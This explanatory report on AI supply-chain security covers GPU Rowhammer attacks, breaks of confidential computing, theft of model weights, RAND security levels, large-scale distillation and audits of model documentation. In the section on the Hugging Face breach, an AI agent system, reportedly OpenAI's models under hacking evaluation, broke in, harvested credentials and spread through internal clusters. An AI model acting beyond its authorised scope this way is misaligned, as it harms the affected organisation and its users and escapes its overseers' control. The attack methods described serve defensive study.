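Ordinary customers can check very little of a GPU's security design and have little choice but to trust the maker, since even specialists have to guess at parts of it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied the security features of NVIDIA's H100, a GPU common in AI data centres. Most of the relevant firmware is closed, so they intercepted messages between the chip and its driver and compared them with NVIDIA's patents. They still couldn't establish which of two small processors inside the GPU prepares its security report, because an NVIDIA talk named one and the patents named the other. They thought this made no difference to security, since both processors belong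 to the trusted part of the chip.

### Flipping bits in a model's weights

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. Opening one row many times in quick succession disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If a cell's charge changes enough before the chip next refreshes it, its bit flips. Researchers call this Rowhammer and have known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

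Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to demonstrate Rowhammer on a discrete NVIDIA GPU. Their attacker runs an ordinary program on a GPU that customers take turns using. They tested an A6000, a workstation card that some cloud companies also rent out, and found eight bit flips across four banks (sections) of its memory after about 30 hours of hammering per bank. They found none on an A100 server GPU or a laptop's RTX 3080.

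The damage depends on which bit flips. Many models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction m. The weight's size is

2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + m/1024).

The top bit of the exponent is worth 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655.

The researchers used four of the flips against five image classifiers. A widely used memory manager immediately reuses memory that a program frees, so the attacker could free a chunk containing a weak cell and wait for the victim's weights to be stored there. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit. In the most damaging of 50 attempts per model, one of these flips reduced average accuracy from 71.3% to 0.08%, and eight attempts were usually enough to cause nearly all of this damage. The other two flips hit the fraction and had almost no effect.

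A model that fails this badly is easy to notice, and reloading it from the checked file restores the weights. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed a more worrying use of the same weakness. They flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may use, to gain access to all of the GPU's memory. They copied a language model's weights and other programs' encryption keys, then took control of the host computer. Renting a whole GPU is therefore not enough protection if an untrusted program runs on it.

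### What error correction prevents

Both attacks required the card's error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. ECC stores extra check bits with the data. On these cards, it can repair one flipped bit in each group of 16 bytes and detect two, but with three or more, its repair may produce a wrong value. In the GPUHammer tests, ECC slowed AI programs by 3 to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. In the GPUBreach study, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default.

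ECC works well when bit flips are rare. If n flips land at random among N groups, about n²/(2N) groups receive two. GPUHammer's eight flips fell in half a gigabyte, or about 34 million groups, so the chance of two landing in the same group was roughly one in a million.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced far more bit flips by concentrating the hammering on the rows that matter. On an A5000, they got about 94,000 flips in a quarter of a gigabyte of memory. From those figures, the same formula predicts 266 double flips. They found 306, along with two triple flips.

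| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000 with ECC off | Effect of turning ECC on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPUHammer | 16 | Stops the attack |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Stops the attack |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Attacker can still crash the card or take over the host |

With ECC on, GPUThor caused an uncorrectable error on the A6000 about once an hour. Each error stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. The researchers also took control of the host computer, after spending four days finding suitable bit flips. They tested ECC only on the A6000, because they rented the other three models of card from a provider that didn't let customers turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) wrongly reports that the takeover worked on all four models with ECC on.

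NVIDIA responded in August 2026 with advice but no patch. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, told its members that NVIDIA recommends turning on both ECC and the IOMMU, a component that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a GPU can reach. NVIDIA expects the IOMMU to "block or substantially limit" a takeover of the host. "Limit" is more accurate, because although most of the errors that Lin and colleagues could exploit worked only with the IOMMU off, one silent triple flip gave them control with both protections on.

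The two settings are still worth using because they make the attack slower and easier to notice. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the card's counter largely stops after a few thousand. A full solution probably requires new hardware with stronger error correction or better defences inside the memory chips.

All four vulnerable cards belong to one generation of workstation GPUs. The same attack produced no bit flips on several others, including the L4, L40 and RTX 4090, or on the A30, which uses the high-bandwidth memory found in data-centre GPUs. The researchers hammered only a gigabyte of memory on each card, and a different hammering pattern might succeed. These experiments have not so far shown a working attack on the kind of GPU that trains the largest models.

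### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to let a customer use a rented machine without trusting the company that runs it. The customer's programs run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the cloud company's software never holds. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extended the idea to GPUs with the H100. A model's owner can use it as follows:

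1. As the GPU starts, a processor inside it checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before running it.
2. The main processor and the GPU each produce a signed report on their state. The GPU's signature depends on a secret key that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture and that only one component can read.
3. The owner checks both signatures and compares the reports with the expected values. *C8s* (2026) describes a system in which one service checks both reports together.
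4. If they match, the owner sends the key that decrypts the weights. Data then travels between the main processor and the GPU in encrypted form.

Reports conflict on whether the weights stay encrypted inside the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves them unencrypted and that its successor, the B100, adds encryption. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that both generations control access to this memory but do not encrypt it. Reading the memory directly would mean opening the GPU's sealed package, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

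Confidential computing also helps against Rowhammer because it gives the whole GPU to one customer's virtual machine, which keeps other customers' programs off the card. It doesn't prevent outages, since the cloud company can switch the machine off.

### Attacks on confidential computing

In October 2025 researchers published an attack on the signed reports. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a device between a server's processor and one of its memory modules. They built the device from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attack also required full control of the server's operating system.

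The device could read only encrypted data, but the processor always encrypts the same value at the same address in the same way. By matching repeated values, the researchers recovered a secret key that Intel's system uses to authenticate its reports. They could then sign a report for an unprotected machine. They could also present a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer as their own, so they didn't have to break the GPU's key. In one test, they ran a language model program without protection while passing both checks.

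The Battering RAM attack, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a module costing less than €50 to extract protected data from servers with an older type of memory. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small board that an attacker can install in minutes. The board blocks selected changes to the server's memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The researchers used it to forge Intel's reports. The attacker must also control the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

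XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's system that needs no physical access. An attacker who controls the hypervisor, the cloud company's software for running virtual machines, can read and change protected memory or forge reports. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers found that even when the report is genuine, an attacker could let a customer check a legitimate server and then divert the connection to a different one. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

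Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both treat such physical attacks as outside what their products protect against, and AMD plans no fix. This position matches the companies' earlier documents, but it weakens the case for confidential computing, because a cloud company's staff can open its servers. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept reports only from machines they know to be in secure buildings, which would help but would require customers to trust whoever guards the building.

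Confidential computing still gives the insurer useful protection against other customers and against many intruders in the cloud company's software. It gives much weaker protection to an owner whose weights are valuable enough for someone to bribe a technician.

### Laboratory results and real attacks

Every attack described here is a demonstration by researchers, and none of their papers reports a real compromise of AI hardware by criminals or spies. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence as of October 2025 that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack.

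This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a silent triple flip produces no error message and a device that only reads memory traffic doesn't change the software. Still, an attacker with a stolen password or an insider's help has little reason to spend days hammering memory.

### What buyers can do

The joint guidance from NCSC-NZ and its partners advises organisations to identify the manufacturers, distributors, retailers and subcontractors behind their AI systems. Contracts should state who is responsible for what, and suppliers should report security incidents when they discover them. Buying from the manufacturer or an authorised dealer gives fewer people a chance to alter the equipment in transit.

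A buyer should also keep an inventory of each device's model, serial number, memory type and firmware version. After GPUThor, OSG asked its members to list their GPU models and memory types so they could see which machines needed attention. An organisation that already had such a list could start work on the settings immediately.

Firmware updates should come from the maker and carry its signature. The H100 checks signatures on some of its firmware, but an old version with a known flaw may still pass, as with signed models. The buyer should therefore compare the installed version with the one recorded in the inventory after each update and repair.

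When equipment arrives, staff can compare serial numbers with the order, look for broken seals and unexpected boards around the memory modules, and install firmware obtained directly from the maker. If a GPU supports confidential computing, they can also request a signed report, which a counterfeit chip without NVIDIA's key should be unable to produce. These precautions are inexpensive, but none of the experiments measured how much tampering they would catch.

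The insurer can't inspect a rented server, so it has to ask the cloud company whether customers share GPUs, whether the IOMMU is on and who can enter the machine room. It can usually check ECC for itself with NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool.

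## Theft of model weights, data and credentials

A thief who wants an AI company's secrets usually has easier ways to get them than attacking its hardware. In one of the best-documented cases, an employee copied files over many months. In another, an intruder collected credentials from inside the company's network. Neither is known to have taken model weights, but weights are not the only thing worth stealing.

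### Ranking what to protect

An asset inventory lists what a company holds, where each copy is and who can open it. To decide what to protect first, the company can ask how valuable each asset is, whether it can be replaced after a theft, and what a thief could do with it. This is one reasonable ranking for a company that trains its own leading models and sells access to them:

| Asset | Value to the owner | Can the owner replace it after a theft? | What a thief could do |
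| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keys and passwords | None by themselves | Yes, often within minutes | Reach everything they unlock |
| Weights of a closed model | Very high | No, the copy stays out | Run the model without restrictions |
| Training methods | Very high | No | Train a rival model with less computing power |
| Users' prompts and logs | High | No | Expose customers, or find passwords they pasted in |
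| Training data | Low for web text, high for experts' work | No | Train on it, or search it for personal details |
| Evaluation results | Moderate | Partly, by fixing the weaknesses | Learn how to make the model fail |
| System prompts | Low | Yes, by rewriting them | Imitate the product or get round its instructions |

Keys come first because they give access to the other assets and are very easy to change. The owner of stolen weights still has the model but can't make it secret again. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the non-profit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

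Training methods are harder to value. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company whose methods are two years ahead needs an eighth of its rival's computing power. A competitor might learn such a method from a conversation or a glance at a screen.

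The insurer would rank its assets differently. Its base model is public, but its old claim letters and its logs contain customers' personal details, so they belong near the top with the keys. The fine-tuned weights belong there too, because an attacker may be able to extract some of the letters from them.

The inventory has to include backups and forgotten copies, since a thief will choose the least protected one. The inventory also helps after a break-in. Trivy's maintainers replaced their credentials after the first theft but missed some, and a complete list would have made that mistake less likely.

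### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face's internal systems by means of a dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack in enough detail to follow its steps:

1. The malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets. One was a loader that runs code supplied with a dataset, much as trust_remote_code does for models. The other let text in a dataset's configuration run as code.
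2. The code ran on a processing worker, a machine that prepares datasets, and the intruder gained control of the underlying server.
3. From there the intruder collected credentials for cloud accounts and for clusters of machines.
4. The intruder used this access to move into several internal clusters over a weekend.

The intruder who breached Hugging Face accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. When the company published its account on 16 July, it was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' or partners' data. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and had verified that its published packages and container images were clean.

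The finding about public models matters most to people who download them, but Hugging Face doesn't explain how it checked the models. If every file matched a hash stored out of the intruder's reach, that would be strong evidence that the files hadn't been changed. A search of the logs would be weaker evidence, because an intruder with enough access can sometimes alter logs.

An AI agent system carried out the attack, and Hugging Face's log of the system's actions contained more than 17,000 events. OpenAI later said its own models had caused the breach while it was evaluating their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

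Hugging Face closed both weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alarms so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend timing had helped the intruder. The more important lesson seems to be that machines that open strangers' files should hold no credentials that work elsewhere, because operators should expect one of those files to run code eventually. LiteLLM's build pipeline had the same fault when it let a security scanner read its publishing token.

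During the investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attacker's log with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another company.

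### Employees and leaked models

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had authorized access to the company's network. Prosecutors said he copied more than 500 confidential files to his own Google Cloud account over a year starting in May 2022, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). In a later indictment, prosecutors raised the number to more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China that proposed to train large models.

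In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that the trade-secret convictions stand. Accounts based on the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, which announced the jury's verdict, are out of date.

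On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years.

Ding uploaded files for a year and downloaded them to his own computer shortly before he left Google. Stronger passwords would not have stopped him, but Google might have caught him sooner by giving fewer people access to the files or by checking for large transfers to personal accounts.

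The weights of at least one leading model, and arguably two, have also leaked irreversibly, according to RAND. Its examples are a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. There may have been others. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public never learned of the vast majority of the major state-run attacks they knew about.

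### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and staging armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack many targets at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
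| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the world's most capable state attackers |

Each level includes the measures of the ones below it. At SL2, a company keeps its weights only on servers, monitors the copies and brings in outsiders to test its defences. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. SL4 adds isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing where available. Researchers have since broken some of the protections of confidential computing in the laboratory.

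Ding's case shows why the step from SL2 to SL3 matters. SL2 doesn't cover insiders at all, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

The levels rest on expert judgement. Nobody has tested whether a company that adopts every SL3 measure can keep out the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, and RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts agreed much more about weaker attackers than about states, so the top two levels are the least certain.

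The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that leading laboratories don't publicly state which level they have reached, and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. A laboratory that allows this falls short of SL2 on storage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more positive about the protection of training methods, and think most leading developers might already follow the practices their framework requires at the lower levels.

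SL5 appears to be a long way off. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is only a first version of the detailed requirements. There is too little evidence to say whether a typical leading laboratory is closer to SL2 or SL3.

### Slowing down the data

Weights have one feature that helps their defenders: they are very large. RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of leading models took up terabytes. A company can therefore limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. The time needed to copy them out is

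time = size / rate.

Transferring a terabyte (1,000,000 megabytes) takes about 11.6 days at one megabyte a second. A connection of one gigabit a second carries 125 megabytes a second, which cuts the time to about 2.2 hours.

An intruder with 60 hours over a weekend could copy 216 gigabytes over the slower connection, about a fifth of the model, or the whole model 27 times over the faster one. The slower connection only delays the theft, but the delay gives the company until well into the following week to notice.

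A language model can send its customers a lot of text under a limit of one megabyte a second. A token of English takes up about four bytes, so the limit allows roughly 250,000 tokens a second. Legitimate copies of the weights, such as those going to a new data centre, would need a separate route with its own approvals.

A thief can get around the limit in several ways. One is to round the weights first, as volunteers do to make GGUF files. Going from 16 bits per weight to four cuts the time from 11.6 days to 2.9. If ten groups of servers each hold a copy and have separate limits, the thief can take a tenth of the weights from each. A patient thief can also stay far below the limit. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the full terabyte would take 116 days. RAND notes that the most capable attackers often remain undetected for years, so a company should also track the total amount of data that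 leaves over months.

Such a limit does little to protect small assets. A key takes up less than a kilobyte and a document describing a training method perhaps a megabyte, so either could be transferred out within about a second. Ding's files could easily have passed through the limit.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers. A billion tokens of these answers is only about four gigabytes, and the teacher's owner sends them out as part of the service it sells.

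The amount of data can be much smaller. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train an Alibaba model. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the student model's developer still needs its own computing power.

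On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that this extraction is the core of how they develop AI.

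According to the agencies, the companies hid their requests by spreading them over many accounts and cloud providers. The companies also used "transfer stations", grey-market services that resell access to American models and bypass regional restrictions. In some requests, they asked a model to write out its reasoning step by step, which is more useful for training than the answer alone. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports from the advisory that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

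The agencies give little evidence that outsiders could check, and one of their timelines is inconsistent. They say that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may mean later updates of R1 and V3, but they don't say so. They also describe the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than government direction, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out.

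China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day as baseless in fact and law (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It argued that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, that American companies have themselves distilled Chinese models, and that the regional restrictions in those companies' user agreements are unfair. It also accused the US of "double standards" and threatened "resolute countermeasures", as translated by Associated Press (2026).

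The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the agencies accept that it can be legitimate. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers build products on Chinese models. Those are open models, whose developers chose to release the weights, so using them is different from opening fraudulent accounts to get round a supplier's rules. The ministry's reply doesn't address the alleged fraud. The charge of double standards is stronger against companies that trained on other people's work. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations who accuse them of doing so illegally.

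It is unclear whether the Chinese campaigns are illegal. CyberScoop describes them as illegal, while AsiaOne states that distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. In Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), a Chinese specialist in intellectual property said that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law offers a clear basis for a case.

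It is also unclear how much the Chinese companies gained. A US official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Comparing models trained with and without the distilled data could settle the question, but only the Chinese companies could do that.

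The agencies recommend that AI companies look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit, and share what they find with one another. Sharing seems useful because a campaign spread over several suppliers may look ordinary to each of them. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers without telling them. This would make the stolen data less valuable, but it is worrying for honest customers. If the insurer sent a backlog of 50,000 difficult letters through a new account, its traffic might look like distillation. The supplier could then give it worse drafts, and the insurer would have no way of knowing why.

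### The cost of strict security

Strict security slows research, but how much depends on the asset. RAND argues that most work with weights doesn't require reading or copying all of them. A researcher who wants to test or fine-tune a model can usually send instructions to a controlled system and get the results back. This is inconvenient for someone who wants to examine the weights directly, but most of a laboratory's work can continue.

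Protecting methods interferes more with daily work, because researchers develop them by talking to each other. The central principle of the framework by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is compartmentalisation, which means that each person knows only what their job requires. At the framework's top two levels, companies would need shielded facilities and government-standard vetting, and would have to restrict researchers' travel and communication. Some of this might require government help. A researcher who can't see a colleague's project can't spot its mistakes or reuse its results, and outside scientists can check less of the work.

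Companies can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. This seems a sensible starting point for most laboratories, since weights are easier to confine and a thief can use them immediately. A few unusually important methods may deserve more protection, at least while they are new. Keeping older methods secret becomes less useful each year if the field keeps improving at close to the rate measured up to 2023.

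### What open-weight developers still have to protect

RAND acknowledges that there is no point in keeping copies of a model's weights secret once the developer has published them. Publishing removes the risk of theft for that model and lets others study it or run it on their own machines, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 during its investigation.

A developer that publishes its model weights still has to keep the official copy intact. Its publishing credentials may be the most valuable thing to steal, because a thief could use them to replace the weights or the chat template.

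Open-weight developers may also have unreleased models, unpublished training methods and data they have no right to share. Those that host the model also hold users' prompts and logs. Contractors who prepare training data may have copies of some of these assets, as the breach at Mercor showed, so the inventory should cover assets that other companies hold.

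## What audits of model and dataset documentation have found

Any inventory of AI assets includes parts made by other people, and the owner has to rely on the makers' documentation for those parts. Researchers have checked this documentation for more than a million models. Most popular models come with some description, but publishers often don't describe the training data, and licence terms tend to disappear when someone builds on a model or dataset.

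### Cards, datasheets and bills of materials

Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed model cards in 2019 to record a model's purpose, tests and known limitations. On Hugging Face, a card is a text page with a short header for details such as the licence and the training datasets. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which describe a dataset's contents, collection method, suitable uses and licence.

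Cards and datasheets are mainly for people to read, while a bill of materials puts each fact in a named field so that a program can search thousands of bills at once. The two main formats are SPDX, maintained by the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security organisation OWASP. SPDX has covered AI models and datasets since version 3.0, and CycloneDX has a similar extension called ML-BOM. Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026), in *AIGen*, explain that both formats treat the bill as a document that developers start during planning and keep updating through training and use.

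AI systems also need an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a system's software components. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 partner agencies and published in July, replaces a US list of minimum elements from 2021. It adds ten elements, including each component's hash and licence and the name of the tool that generated the SBOM. The agencies also expect SBOM authors to mark unknown information explicitly, so that nobody mistakes a blank for the absence of a component.

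### The G7's minimum elements

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which adds AI-specific entries to the ordinary list. It has 50 elements in seven clusters, all voluntary. This is a shortened, invented example for the insurer's fine-tuned model:

| Cluster | What it covers | Sample entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata (10 elements) | The list itself: author, version, format, tool, date, signature | Insurer's AI team; version 1.3; CycloneDX; made after the build on 2 November 2026 |
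| System-level properties (9) | The whole system: components, data flows, intended use | Claim-letter assistant 2.1; letters go through a gateway to the insurer's own model or a hosted one, then to an employee |
| Models (13) | Identity, producer, hash, origin, training, limits, licence | ClaimDraft 4; fine-tuned from a named base model at a recorded version; file hash; Apache-2.0; tested only on English letters |
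| Dataset properties (10) | Content, origin, sensitivity, hash, licence | 12,000 of the insurer's letters and 3,000 written by a named model; contains personal details; internal use only |
| Infrastructure (2) | Software and hardware needed to run the system | PyTorch 2.10.0; GPU driver version; link to the hardware list |
| Security properties (4) | Protections, certifications, known vulnerabilities | Hash check at start-up; input filter; link to the vendor's vulnerability page |
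| Key performance indicators (2) | Security tests and day-to-day operation | Obeyed hidden instructions in 3 of 200 test letters; available 99.8% of the time |

The insurer can fill in most of this because it did the fine-tuning itself. It can't compute a hash for the hosted model that handles difficult letters, because it never receives the file. The working group tells authors to enter "unknown" in such cases. The insurer would probably have to enter the same for much of the base model's training data.

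Under the guidance, a model's description covers its origin, capabilities and weaknesses. If the insurer names the base model only in a sentence there, a program searching for every descendant of a compromised model could miss the insurer's model. It would be safer to also list the base model as a separate component, using the element that records when one component derives from another.

The working group also considered an element for a system's level of autonomy but left it out, partly because countries may treat autonomy differently. This is a gap for AI agents, because the damage a compromised component can do depends heavily on what the agent may do without approval.

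### How much publishers write down

The most popular models have the best documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open models on Hugging Face in January 2026. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covered 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Across Hugging Face as a whole, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted model cards, and *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier figures for licences and training data.

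| Models on Hugging Face | With a model card | With a licence | Naming training datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 most downloaded | 99.6% | 85.0% | Not reported |
| More than 100 downloads | Not reported | 73.1% | 39.4% |
| All public models | 67.0% | 35.0% | 7.1% |

Many model cards contain little information. The median card has about 238 words, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Chae and colleagues found safety information for 75.2% of the top 500 models, but they searched for keywords, so a card with only a general warning could count. Cards rarely described how the developers had tested for a problem or when the model's safeguards failed.

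Among those 500 models, the number of downloads had almost no relation to the number of safety keywords in the documentation. The developer mattered more. Meta and Google used more safety keywords than Alibaba's Qwen team. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that more popular models had longer cards. The two results are compatible because all 500 models were already very popular.

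Two smaller studies looked at what the cards contain. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 cards and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation results and computing needs, but over 80% contained nothing on interpretability (how to understand why the model gives its answers). *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports that a manual inspection of 500 models' cards found significant gaps, even in information the researchers considered mandatory. Models with better documentation performed only slightly better, so a thorough card is little evidence that a model is good.

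### What a completeness score measures

Erfan and colleagues ran OWASP's AIBOM Generator on nearly 98,000 models. The tool uses information from a model's Hugging Face page to produce an AI bill of materials in CycloneDX format, then scores its completeness out of 100. Scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7, with an average of 54.3. These scores overstate how complete the documentation is, because the tool awards 20 points for fields it fills in itself, such as the bill of materials' serial number.

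Only 16.7% of the lists mentioned technical limitations, and 9.8% mentioned a safety assessment. Almost every list had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions (0.2%) were meaningful, and the rest were placeholder text. Models with one kind of documentation also tended to have others. Limitations were mentioned for 49% of models with both a named research paper and a named training dataset, compared with 7% of models with neither.

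Some of the lowest figures probably reflect the generator's limitations. It found no evaluation metrics or intended uses for any model, whereas *AI Transparency Atlas* found evaluation metrics on more than 90% of cards. Different samples can't explain a gap that large, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction method may affect which fields appear. The study therefore gives a good picture of what an automatically generated list contains today, but it understates what publishers have written.

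### Tools that fill in the list

Pepe and colleagues built AIGen, which fills in documentation fields by copying what it can from the logs of a training run and using a language model to write the rest from the project's code and existing documentation. They tested it on eight open-source projects and judged 59% of the 124 resulting fields perfect and another 32% good. Fields copied from logs, such as training settings, were consistently perfect. The language model sometimes invented details, and it often couldn't describe a model's limitations because the project's files didn't mention them.

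The researchers evaluated their own tool, and they had first added logging to the projects, so most companies should expect worse results. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports, for example, that in a 2024 trial at a large multinational software company, automatic collection filled only 40% of the fields for third-party models.

Tools for ordinary software have gaps as well. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes a test in which four popular tools gave little or no information about suppliers. One of them was Trivy, the scanner through which attackers reached LiteLLM.

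### Licences lost along the way

A missing licence can make a component unusable, because copyright law normally reserves all rights the owner hasn't granted. The Data Provenance Initiative, a project by Longpre and colleagues, reported that many datasets had no explicit licence documentation and that some permissive labels didn't match the underlying sources. Later audits have traced licences from datasets to models to applications.

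*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 28,724 supply chains in which the dataset, model and application all had a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache-2.0. These licences allow almost any use but require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. The licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Only 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models had both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of applications on GitHub.

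A publisher who selected "Apache-2.0" on Hugging Face probably meant to allow reuse and seems unlikely to sue. The missing notice still causes trouble for careful users, because they can't pass it on.

Restrictions that disappear are a more serious problem. In an earlier audit, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that 35.5% of links between a model and an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Their 2026 study, *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains and found that 62.3% included at least one part with no declared licence. They then examined the chains in which all three parts had a licence:

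| Type of licence on the dataset | Share of chains where it reached the application |
| --- | --- |
| Permissive (almost any use) | 95.1% |
| Share-alike (derivatives must keep the same terms) | 4.7% |
| Any other type with substantial restrictions | Below 7% |

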